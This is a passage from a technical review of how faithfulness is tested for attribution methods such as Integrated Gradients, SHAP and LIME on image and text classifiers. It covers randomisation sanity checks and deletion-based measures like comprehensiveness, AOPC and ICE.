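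They used four measures of similarity. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels by score. One version keeps the signs of the scores, and the other takes absolute values first, so a pixel that counts strongly against a class ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. When they compared Integrated Gradients maps with random noise, all four measures were close to 0.

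### Results for images

The main experiment used Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 stages. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed at any stage. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a coarser map from GradCAM, failed for the same reason. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable maps with trained and random weights. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed.

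For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, as did SSIM and the edge comparison, and the shape of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. In the label test, many signs changed, but a handwritten zero was still recognisable in the map. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

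Integrated Gradients passed on signed ranks and failed on the other measures. Summaries of these results often leave out such differences between measures. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) says that Integrated Gradients fails the checks on images. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) says that only two of the tested methods "fully passed", but adds that some measures contradicted the visual impression.

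### How the input survives random weights

Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the distance between the input and the baseline. Random weights make the gradient random, but they don't affect the distance. The table shows four features with invented gradients.

| Feature | Distance from baseline | Trained gradient | Trained score | Random gradient | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
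| A | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.4 | −4 |
| B | 4 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.7 | −0.14 |

Both sets of scores rank the features in the order A, B, C, D by absolute value, so their rank correlation is 1. The absolute gradients on their own have a rank correlation of 0, so the agreement comes entirely from the distances. When the signs are kept, the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.2.

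Adebayo and colleagues make the same point with a linear model, for which Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's weight by its distance from the baseline. If the weights are random, the attribution map is a noisy copy of the input. (Their formula mistakenly halves the scores, which would violate completeness, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, measured how much this matters for handwritten digits. They were responding to an earlier short paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that networks with random weights and trained networks give similar explanations. In their reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, point out that nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit image are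 black. With a black baseline, those pixels score exactly zero for any network. If a share $p$ of the scores is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute values is about

$$1 - \frac{(1-p)^3}{1-p^3},$$

which is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. The correlation of nearly 1 in the earlier paper therefore came mostly from the choice of baseline.

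When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the pixel values, because pixel values multiplied by random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to 0. The sum of the scores also approached zero as they randomised the network. A viewer would not notice this, because software usually rescales every map to the same brightness range.

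The reply does not resolve the problem, because people look at the pictures. In their fuller paper, published later in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues report the signed correlations but still object that the maps look alike. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisations need more care, and say they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy.

The network's architecture can also preserve the input's structure in the attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single random filter applied to three-by-three blocks of pixels. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding filter positions are active. This pattern is constant across a uniform patch of sky but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even though the network is untrained.

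### Adding up or taking the norm

Text differs from images here because a token's score combines hundreds of embedding dimensions. If $d_j$ is the input's difference from the baseline on dimension $j$ and $g_j$ is the average gradient, software usually computes the score by summing the products $d_jg_j$. With random gradients, some products are positive and some negative, so they largely cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues give this cancellation as the main reason the input affects the scores less in text than in images, along with the lack of strong spatial patterns in embeddings.

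Some software takes the norm of the products instead of their sum. Suppose the embedding of "superb" is 10 per cent farther from the baseline than that of "acting", and all the gradients are random with the same spread. The absolute value of the sum then ranks "superb" above "acting" 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The norm does so over 99 per cent of the time if there are 768 dimensions, as in the standard BERT model, and each contributes about equally to the distance. This is because the norm averages out the randomness of the gradients, so the words are ranked by their distance from the baseline.

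Real networks with random weights do not produce gradients this uniform, so the effect will be weaker in practice. Still, a test using norms may give a much higher similarity score than one using sums, even for the same method and model.

### Integrated Gradients on BERT

Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran both tests on a BERT classifier trained on SST2. They randomised the classification layer first, then BERT's layers from top to bottom, with ten random draws at each stage. Each time, they used cosine similarity to compare the new scores with the original ones. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of scores are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

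The median similarity and median rank correlations were close to 0 when the scores came from a randomised model, so Integrated Gradients passed the test. Including the multiplication by distance in the calculation made little difference, whereas on images it roughly doubled the SSIM between the original and randomised maps.

The experiment's main results come from one sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", though a repetition on ten texts gave similar patterns. The evidence from the label test is a picture of highlighted sentences in which the two models' scores look quite different. With only about seven tokens, unrelated scores often have a cosine similarity of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance, so a single draw is weak evidence. It is also unsurprising that the correlations varied more than they did for images.

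A single large score can also dominate cosine similarity. The scores (10, 2, −1, 1) and (10, −2, 1, −1) have a similarity of 0.89, although every token but the first has changed sign. If only the first changes sign, the similarity is −0.89. A median similarity near zero could therefore come from a mixture of strongly positive and strongly negative similarities, with the same token having the largest score, ignoring sign, each time. A reader who looked only at how strongly each word was coloured would then see much the same heat-map.

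Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that scores are more sensitive to random weights on text than on images. They use SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, so part of the difference may come from the measures. Their signed rank correlations on images fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomised, as they did on text. The cancellation of products is a good reason to expect a real difference, but a fair comparison would need the same measure for both.

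### SHAP and a random classification head

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) included SHAP in their tests in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They used BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both, with four datasets: financial headlines, SST2, IMDB reviews and short biographies. For each of the sixteen combinations, they trained two models from different random starting points and made an "untrained" one by randomising only the classification head, the few layers on top of the language model. To compare two explanations, they took the top quarter of the tokens in each and calculated the number of tokens in both quarters as a percentage of the number in either.

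| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| Chance | 14 | 14 |

SHAP's overlap was much lower when one model was untrained than when both were trained, so sampling error can't explain the drop, and SHAP's scores clearly depended on the head. The overlap was 85 in one of the sixteen combinations, RoBERTa on IMDB, where the untrained model almost never changed its prediction, however many words Zafar and colleagues removed. Without that combination, SHAP's average falls to 25.

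For Integrated Gradients, the two figures are close, and in seven of the sixteen combinations they are within ten points of each other. Zafar and colleagues took the norm over embedding dimensions, which removes the signs, whereas SHAP already gives one signed number per token. Taking the norm could explain some of the gap between the methods. The plain gradient, which passed on images, shows no drop here.

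The untrained models also kept much of what they had learned. On SST2, the untrained BERT model was right only 21 per cent of the time. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the model must be responding to sentiment but attaching the wrong labels to it. A faithful explanation of this model would highlight many of the same words as before, with their signs reversed. The overlap would then be large for a method with unsigned scores and small for one with signed scores, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

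Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure that the methods found influential words in the untrained models better than random scores did. It is hard to see why, since a network with random weights still responds more to some words than to others, and a good attribution method should identify them.

They also interpret the limited overlap between two trained models as a failure, because the models agreed on 88 to 98 per cent of their predictions. But implementation invariance does not apply to models that only agree on most labels, since they can rely on different words.

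*More Than Words*, by some of the same researchers, repeats the test with scores for whole sentences. With SHAP and BERT on IMDB, the top-scoring quarters from the trained and untrained models had no sentences in common in 49 per cent of reviews, and no tokens in common in 8 per cent. *More Than Words* treats the difference as a sign that sentence scores are more robust, but chance could account for much of it. In a review of eight sentences, two randomly chosen pairs of sentences have no sentence in common 54 per cent of the time, whereas two random quarters of 200 tokens almost always share some. With Integrated Gradients, sentence scores did worse than token scores on this test.

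All these text results date from 2021 and concern models released in 2018 and 2019, so they do not show how the scores behave in the much larger models released since.

### When the scores should stay similar

The tests assume that a faithful explanation will look very different for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether this is true depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network relies on the digit and a random network also responds to it, so similar maps may both be correct.

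They designed tasks in which the trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. In another, each picture paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with one that did not, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation, which had clearly failed before, now gave different maps for the two networks, and it highlighted the espresso in the paired pictures. They tested only this method and the plain gradient, so the results are not direct evidence about Integrated Gradients or SHAP.

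Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that nearly every method may pass once the tasks are chosen carefully, and that the test will then no longer help people choose between methods. A defender of the original test could answer that a radiologist has to work with bone X-rays. If maps from a trained and a random network look the same on those, it doesn't help the radiologist that they differ on paired pictures of espressos and baboons. A text version of the paired pictures would join a review to an unrelated passage, with the label depending only on the review.

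Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also object to the order in which the test randomises the layers. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, still with its trained weights, and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to some feature, neither does $g(\phi(x))$, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful method has to give that feature a score near zero both before and after randomisation. For instance, if BERT's lower layers had learned to ignore commas, commas would score near zero with any classification head.

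They illustrate this by randomising every layer above the twelfth in VGG-16, an image network. The surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed irrelevant, and some outlines, such as those of a fish and a flagstick, stayed visible. Randomising from the input upwards would destroy $\phi$ first and avoid this particular problem.

Networks with residual connections keep even more of their behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, its outputs for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. Because the model has changed only in part, a faithful map should also stay similar. BERT has residual connections around each of its layers, so randomising one layer at a time is a weak test for it.

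### How noise passes

Taken as a contest, with the least similar maps winning, the weight test favours methods whose scores are noisy. Binder and colleagues show this from the formula for SSIM. SSIM multiplies two fractions. The first compares the average scores in two corresponding patches $A$ and $B$ of the maps. The second compares their patterns, and with a small constant $C$ it is

$$\frac{C + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}.$$

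If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and this fraction becomes $C/(C + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B))$, which is close to 0 unless the scores hardly vary. Random numbers newly drawn for every map would therefore get almost the best possible result. Gradients in ReLU networks are themselves noisy, which may partly explain why the plain gradient did so well. In tests that covered up parts of an image, Binder and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking, with guided backpropagation clearly beating the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

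A faithful method must still pass the weight test when the randomised model uses its input differently. Passing shows that the scores depend on the weights, but not that they depend on them in the right way. A method that reversed the sign of every correct score would do exactly as well as the correct scores on all the signed measures, although it would mark "superb" as evidence against the film. Integrated Gradients scores for BERT on SST2 changed almost completely when the weights were random, yet in the planted-cue experiments, on the same kind of model and the same dataset, the version with a zero baseline usually failed to rank a decisive token first.

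## Tests that delete or replace the highlighted words

Most comparisons of attribution methods on text use a simpler test than planting cues or randomising weights. Researchers delete or replace the highest-scoring words, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. If "superb" led a classifier to call a film review positive, the classifier should rate the review less positive without that word. The test works on any model and any text and needs only a few extra runs. The result is hard to interpret, however, because deleting or replacing a word can also damage the text, and that damage may itself change the output.

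### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r),$$

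where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words and $p(r)$ is the probability when only those words remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose a classifier gives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explanation ranks "superb" first. If the probability is 0.55 without "superb" and 0.95 for "superb" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is −0.05. The negative value means the model is more confident with the single word than with the whole review, which is plausible because "thin" is absent.

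The result depends on how many words the test removes. One version in *ERASER* removes as many as the annotators marked on average in that dataset. Another removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and averages the results, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k)\big]$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of shares, five in this case, and $r_k$ is the set of words that the $k$-th share covers. At $k = 0$ nothing is missing, so the first term is zero.

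In a nine-word review, the first three shares all round up to one word, the fourth to two words and the fifth to five. If the probability is 0.50 without the top two words and 0.45 without the top five, the six terms are 0, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, which average 0.32. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) counts each number of words only once and leaves out the zero, which would give 0.40 for the same explanation. Figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare even when both are called "comprehensiveness".

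All these measures use only the ranking of the words. Doubling every score would not change the results, so a good result does not show that a word with a score of 0.3 contributed 0.3.

A correct explanation can also score badly on these tests. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a probability of 0.95. Deleting only "superb" leaves the probability unchanged, so comprehensiveness for the top word is zero even though the model uses both words. Averaging the scores from deleting different shares of the words reduces this problem, because the larger deletions remove both.

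### Early comparisons

DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, the plain gradient and attention weights, which describe how much a layer of the model draws on each token. They also scored random rankings as a baseline. The table shows average comprehensiveness on four of the datasets: e-SNLI (pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second), film reviews, FEVER (factual claims with source texts) and Evidence Inference (reports of clinical trials).

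| Dataset | LIME | Gradient | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.081 |
| Film reviews | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.006 | 0.046 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. The scores need to be compared with the random column. On e-SNLI, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.105, only slightly above the 0.081 for random words. On sufficiency, where lower is better, attention did worse than random words on that dataset, at 0.583 against 0.487.

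*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the opposite ranking. The study tested BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets. It replaced tokens with mask tokens in steps of 10 per cent, from 0 to 100, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of lost performance. Gradient-based methods were the most faithful by this measure. LIME, single-word removal and Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orders of the words, were less faithful and took longer to compute.

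The two studies differ in ways that could explain the reversal. *ERASER* deletes words and measures the change in probability, while Atanasova and colleagues replace words with masks and measure the model's accuracy across the dataset. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.60 raises comprehensiveness, but it doesn't change a two-class prediction, so accuracy stays the same. Atanasova and colleagues also computed their single-word removal scores by setting tokens to zero but used masks in the test, so the scores were based on a different kind of removal from the one tested.

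Neither study included Integrated Gradients. Atanasova and colleagues tested gradient × input, which had found planted cues in BERT exactly as often as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. They combined the values across embedding dimensions in two ways, by taking the norm and by averaging. Averaging gives the same ranking as summing, which is how practitioners usually combine the values for Integrated Gradients. The table gives the results for BERT, averaged over the deletion test and four other properties, such as agreement with human annotators.

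| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Random | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

The gradient-based methods that did well in this study were mainly the versions that discard signs. The version most like ordinary Integrated Gradients did much worse, and on film reviews both it and Shapley value sampling fell below random scores. These figures combine five properties, so they are only indirect evidence about deletion.

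Later deletion tests of Integrated Gradients and SHAP mostly compare variants of the same method, such as different baselines or value functions.

### KernelSHAP, LIME and single-word removal in 2026

Delaunay tested SHAP on a recent kind of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers in one pass, without generating any text. The main comparison used Tev1-0.8B, an 800-million-parameter model from Together AI. It covered 100 inputs from e-SNLI and from artificial notes about emergency patients, which the model had to sort by urgency. KernelSHAP ran the model on up to 512 subsets of the words in each text. Delaunay treated the models as black boxes and so did not test Integrated Gradients, which needs gradients.

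| Method | e-SNLI comprehensiveness | e-SNLI sufficiency | Patient notes comprehensiveness | Patient notes sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word removal | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.433 | 0.059 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.464 | −0.022 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.453 | −0.065 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.446 | −0.053 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.056 | 0.393 |

SHAP did well in these tests. On e-SNLI, deleting the words it ranked highest lowered the probability more than three times as much as deleting random words did. On the patient notes, it lowered the probability about eight times as much. KernelSHAP and LIME differed by only about 0.01, which means little with 100 inputs.

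Single-word removal scores each word by how far the probability falls when that word alone is missing. When the test deletes only one word in the same way, no other method can do better, because single-word removal ranks the word with the largest effect first. Its lower averages must therefore come from deletions of more than one word. For example, a patient note might contain two warnings, either of which is enough for the answer "immediate". Single-word removal gives both a score near zero, while KernelSHAP also runs the model on texts that lack both, so it can give them higher scores.

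The result of a test also depends on whether it measures log-odds or probability. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two warnings lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Across four models, KernelSHAP computed on log-odds significantly outperformed ordinary KernelSHAP when the test measured log-odds, but there was no detectable difference when it measured probability.

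SHAP has an advantage in these tests because KernelSHAP fits its scores to the model's outputs for texts with words deleted, and the tests measure the same kind of output. LIME has the same advantage, but Integrated Gradients never runs the model on a text with a word deleted. SHAP's advantage should be greatest when its value function removes words in the same way as the test. This advantage is not a problem for a user who wants to know what deleting words would do, but it makes a good test result weaker evidence that SHAP's scores describe how the model processed the complete text.

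### When any removal lowers the output

A test that deletes half the words of a review leaves an input unlike the text the model was trained on. The probability of the original prediction may then fall because the missing words mattered, or because the model handles fragments badly whichever words are missing.

Delaunay's random rankings show how large the second effect can be. On e-SNLI, replacing words with a mask placeholder instead of deleting them raised comprehensiveness for random words from 0.195 to 0.297. These models had not learned what the placeholder means. KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584, so its lead over random words shrank from 0.46 to 0.29. Comprehensiveness for random words was also higher with the placeholder in the other three combinations of dataset and question type.

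Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's response to text unlike its training data depends partly on chance factors, including the random weights from which training began. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every complete review but respond differently to a fragment such as "thin acting superb". The same ranking of words would then look faithful for one classifier and unfaithful for the other.

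A change in training can affect a model's test results without affecting its accuracy. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case concerned. They then trained it again with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. Classification performance stayed the same, but the sufficiency of SHAP explanations worsened in all five training runs and at all three thresholds. It worsened in the same way when they shuffled the word pairs in the penalty so that it no longer targeted stereotypes. A sufficiency score cannot show whether SHAP became less faithful to the retrained models, or whether the models became more sensitive to missing words while SHAP stayed as faithful as before.

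A developer can build a model for which even random explanations score well. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that recognises whether an input is a complete text, the highlighted words alone or the remainder. It then changes the model's output for the two incomplete kinds of input and leaves predictions on complete texts the same. On Evidence Inference, this raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of random words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

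Ordinary classifiers don't contain such a detector, but any model that becomes uncertain when it receives a damaged text will make every explanation score somewhat better than it should. In the rigged model, LIME's high score of 0.66 is barely above the 0.65 for random words.

### ICE

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the comparison with random words into the test itself. ICE keeps the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and damages the rest, so it is a test of sufficiency. It measures how much of the original output survives:

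$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the output for the complete text, $s(x_r)$ the output for the altered text and $s(\varnothing)$ the output for an empty text. The test repeats the measurement with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of those sets that score worse than the explanation's tokens, and it should be about half for tokens chosen at random.

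Basu and Chakraborty illustrate how to calculate retention and win rate with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model's output is 0.78 for the whole phrase and 0.50 for an empty text, a difference of 0.28. If the output is 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, it is still 0.22 above the output for an empty text, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If the pair scores higher than 46 of 50 random pairs, its win rate is 92 per cent.

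ICE removes words either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens that would give away a label. In the example, replacement lowers the output to 0.61 and the win rate to 68 per cent, although the explanation has not changed.

Basu and Chakraborty's main experiment covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. The four tasks, with 500 texts each, are sentiment in single sentences, sentiment in whole film reviews, e-SNLI and the topics of news articles. The explanations come from attention weights and plain gradients. Basu and Chakraborty did not test Integrated Gradients on these models because the larger ones would have needed too much memory, and they did not test SHAP at all. The experiment is therefore direct evidence about deletion tests but only indirect evidence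 about Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

The choice between deletion and replacement could reverse the conclusion about whether a method was faithful. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4 per cent with deletion but 42.6 per cent with replacement. The gradient's win rate was 83.7 per cent with deletion and 83.4 per cent with replacement. With deletion alone, the two methods would have seemed about equally faithful. Because the gradient's win rate barely changed, replacement probably did not simply make the texts unusable, but this does not show which result for attention is right.

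Most of the differences were smaller. In 23 of the 28 comparisons for attention, the win rates from deletion and replacement were on the same side of 55 per cent, the level that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. Replacement often gave the higher win rate on whole film reviews. For Llama 3.2, the rate on those reviews was 71.3 per cent with deletion and 91.8 per cent with replacement, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review does more harm than filling the gaps with unrelated words.

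In 18 of the 56 settings with deletion, 14 with gradients and four with attention, the explanation did worse than random words, meaning that its win rate was below 50 per cent. Half of these 18 win rates were between 45 and 50 per cent. With 500 texts, choosing tokens at random could easily give a win rate 2.5 points away from 50, so figures such as 49.4 and 49.6 are not evidence of failure. Some other results are clear evidence, such as the 29.5 per cent win rate of GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI. In several short reviews, Llama 3.1's gradients ranked "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous" and beat none of the random sets.

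Other test settings also affect the results. GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 72.7 per cent on review sentences with one prompt and 43.4 per cent with a shorter one. On German texts, the win rate rose from 47.2 to 66.6 per cent when the test kept half the tokens instead of a tenth. In a trial on 100 review sentences, the win rate was 59.8 per cent when the test deleted tokens and about 13 per cent when it replaced them with placeholders. Basu and Chakraborty concluded that such masking doesn't work for models that predict each token from the ones before it.

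The random control ensures that the same number of words is deleted in each case, but it doesn't control for how natural the remaining text is. An explanation that happens to keep an unbroken phrase, such as "the acting is superb", may score better than scattered random words partly because the phrase reads like normal text.

### Integrated Gradients in a smaller ICE test

A supplementary experiment applies ICE to BERT and does include Integrated Gradients. On single review sentences, its sufficiency score (higher is better here) was 0.492, compared with 0.617 for LIME and 0.394 for the plain gradient. On whole reviews, it came last of the four methods, scoring 0.149 against 0.519 for the gradient. Integrated Gradients did not significantly beat random tokens on any text in the five datasets. Basu and Chakraborty describe its results on this kind of model as strong, but these figures don't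 support that.

The figure of zero also overstates the failure. This experiment used 100 random sets per text, so the lowest possible p-value, for an explanation that beat all of them, was 1/101, or 0.0099. Basu and Chakraborty apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits false discoveries when there are many tests. With 500 texts and a limit of 10 per cent, a p-value of 0.0099 counts as significant only if at least 50 texts have one that low. If Integrated Gradients had beaten every random set on 40 of the 500 texts, the reported rate would still have been zero, although chance alone would produce only about five such texts.

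The correction also explains why no rate in the results falls between zero and 11.4 per cent. LIME reached 11.4 per cent on the review sentences, while on whole reviews the gradient reached 57.4 per cent and attention reached 33.2 per cent. Integrated Gradients did worse than these, but it may still have done better than chance.

### Deletion tests and human judgement

Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion test results with the words that people consider important. They tested GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI, where annotators had marked the evidence. For each text, they measured how far an explanation's top tokens overlapped with the annotators' and correlated this overlap with the win rate. Every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. With roughly 350 to 490 texts per setting, the results rule out a strong correlation but not one below about 0.14.

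*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of evidence marked by human annotators, for models ranging from logistic regression to RoBERTa, and found that even this evidence did not necessarily score well. A model can rely on words that no person would mark. People may also stop marking once they have found enough evidence, so deleting the words they marked can leave plenty of evidence in the text.

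The earlier comparisons show similar disagreements between human annotations and deletion tests. In *ERASER*, attention matched the human evidence on clinical trials far better than the gradient did, yet its comprehensiveness there was slightly below zero. In Delaunay's patient notes, 55 to 56 per cent of the top words from single-word removal were in the sentences that contained the medical warning, compared with 48 to 49 per cent for KernelSHAP and about 33 per cent for random words, but KernelSHAP scored better on comprehensiveness. Agreement with human annotations measures plausibility, so it can't be used to determine which deletion test best measures faithfulness.

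### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy for image models called ROAR. It removes the highest-scoring features from every training and test example, trains a new model on the damaged data, and measures the new model's accuracy. The damaged test examples are no longer off-distribution, because the new model was trained on examples damaged in the same way. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the highest-scoring features were more useful than randomly chosen ones.

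This test can mislead when words are redundant. If "superb" and "wonderful" usually occur together, a model retrained on reviews without "superb" will learn to use "wonderful", and accuracy will hardly fall even if the original scores were right. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by masking a share of the tokens, retraining, scoring the remaining tokens with the new model, and masking again. In the example, "wonderful" would get a high score in the second round and be masked too.

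Madsen and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, gradient × input and attention on LSTM and RoBERTa classifiers. No method was reliably the most faithful, because the results depended on both the model and the task. These models are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on a current large language model, which would be very expensive to retrain after every round of masking.

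Retraining also changes what the test measures. The accuracy of the new models shows how much information about the label the masked words carried in the data. It doesn't show whether the original model relied on those words, which a user needs to know to explain one of that model's decisions. The positions of the masks might also help the new models predict the label, since they depend on scores that the original model computed for a particular class.

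### Training on damaged text

Hase and colleagues suggest including texts with missing words when first training the classifier, so that it learns to handle the inputs the test will create. This takes less computation and lets the test examine the same model that people will use, but it isn't an option for a model that has already been trained.

F-Fidelity, by Zheng and colleagues (2025), fine-tunes an existing model on damaged inputs before testing the explanation. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests whether the explanation would be faithful if the model understood damaged texts. They argue that an auditor should test the model as it stands. They also say that fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset, while ICE takes minutes.

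The objection is fair, but ICE still partly has the problem that fine-tuning addresses. Its replacement method turns the example about the film into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is not normal English, so a low win rate on such texts could still reflect how the unmodified model handles nonsense. For news topics, a replacement token could also indicate the topic, because the filter had blocked no words. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that this happens rarely, and found no significant difference in win rates between contaminated and clean texts.

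### Normalised scores

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness, which affects comparisons between models. For each model and text, the area over the curve has a lowest and a highest possible value, and the order in which words are removed determines where it falls between them. The paper rescales the result to its position between those limits.

Suppose the area can range from 0.10 to 0.50 for one model and from 0.30 to 0.90 for another. An explanation with an area of 0.40 on the first model has a normalised score of (0.40 − 0.10)/0.40 = 0.75, while one with an area of 0.48 on the second has a score of (0.48 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.30. The second explanation therefore ranks higher on raw area but lower after normalisation.

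Finding the exact limits requires trying every order in which the words can be removed. A nine-word review has 362,880 possible orders, and longer texts require an approximate search. Normalising cannot change which method ranks highest for a single text and model, because it rescales all the methods' results in the same way. It also doesn't fix the damaged inputs. The order that sets the upper limit might have a large effect because it produces fragments that confuse the model.

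### Models that train on masked text

Some models meet masked text throughout their training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents one such model, Steerling-8B. For each training text, the procedure draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and masks each token with that probability, so the model trains on texts with anywhere from a few to nearly all of their tokens masked. Its developer, Guide Labs, says that this makes removing tokens in-distribution "by construction".

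This is a better starting point than BERT's lighter masking, and it needs neither retraining nor a separate copy of the model. But a deletion test removes exactly the words that decide a prediction, which random masking seldom does. And if a test masks "superb" in a review full of praise, the model may infer a favourable word from the rest of the review, so the output may barely fall even though "superb" influenced the original prediction.

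## Agreement between methods, and what readers infer from the scores

In the film review from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, the gradient norm ranked the name "eastwood" first, Integrated Gradients ranked it in the middle, and LIME and gradient × input ranked it last. The first and last rankings may be compatible, because the gradient norm has no sign. A name that counted strongly against the predicted class would come first by the norm and last by a signed score. The middle ranking from Integrated Gradients is harder to reconcile with the others.

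### Measured agreement on text

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared six methods in *Order in the Court*, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. Two datasets contain film reviews (SST2 and IMDB), and the other three, including SNLI, contain pairs of sentences. The models were DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

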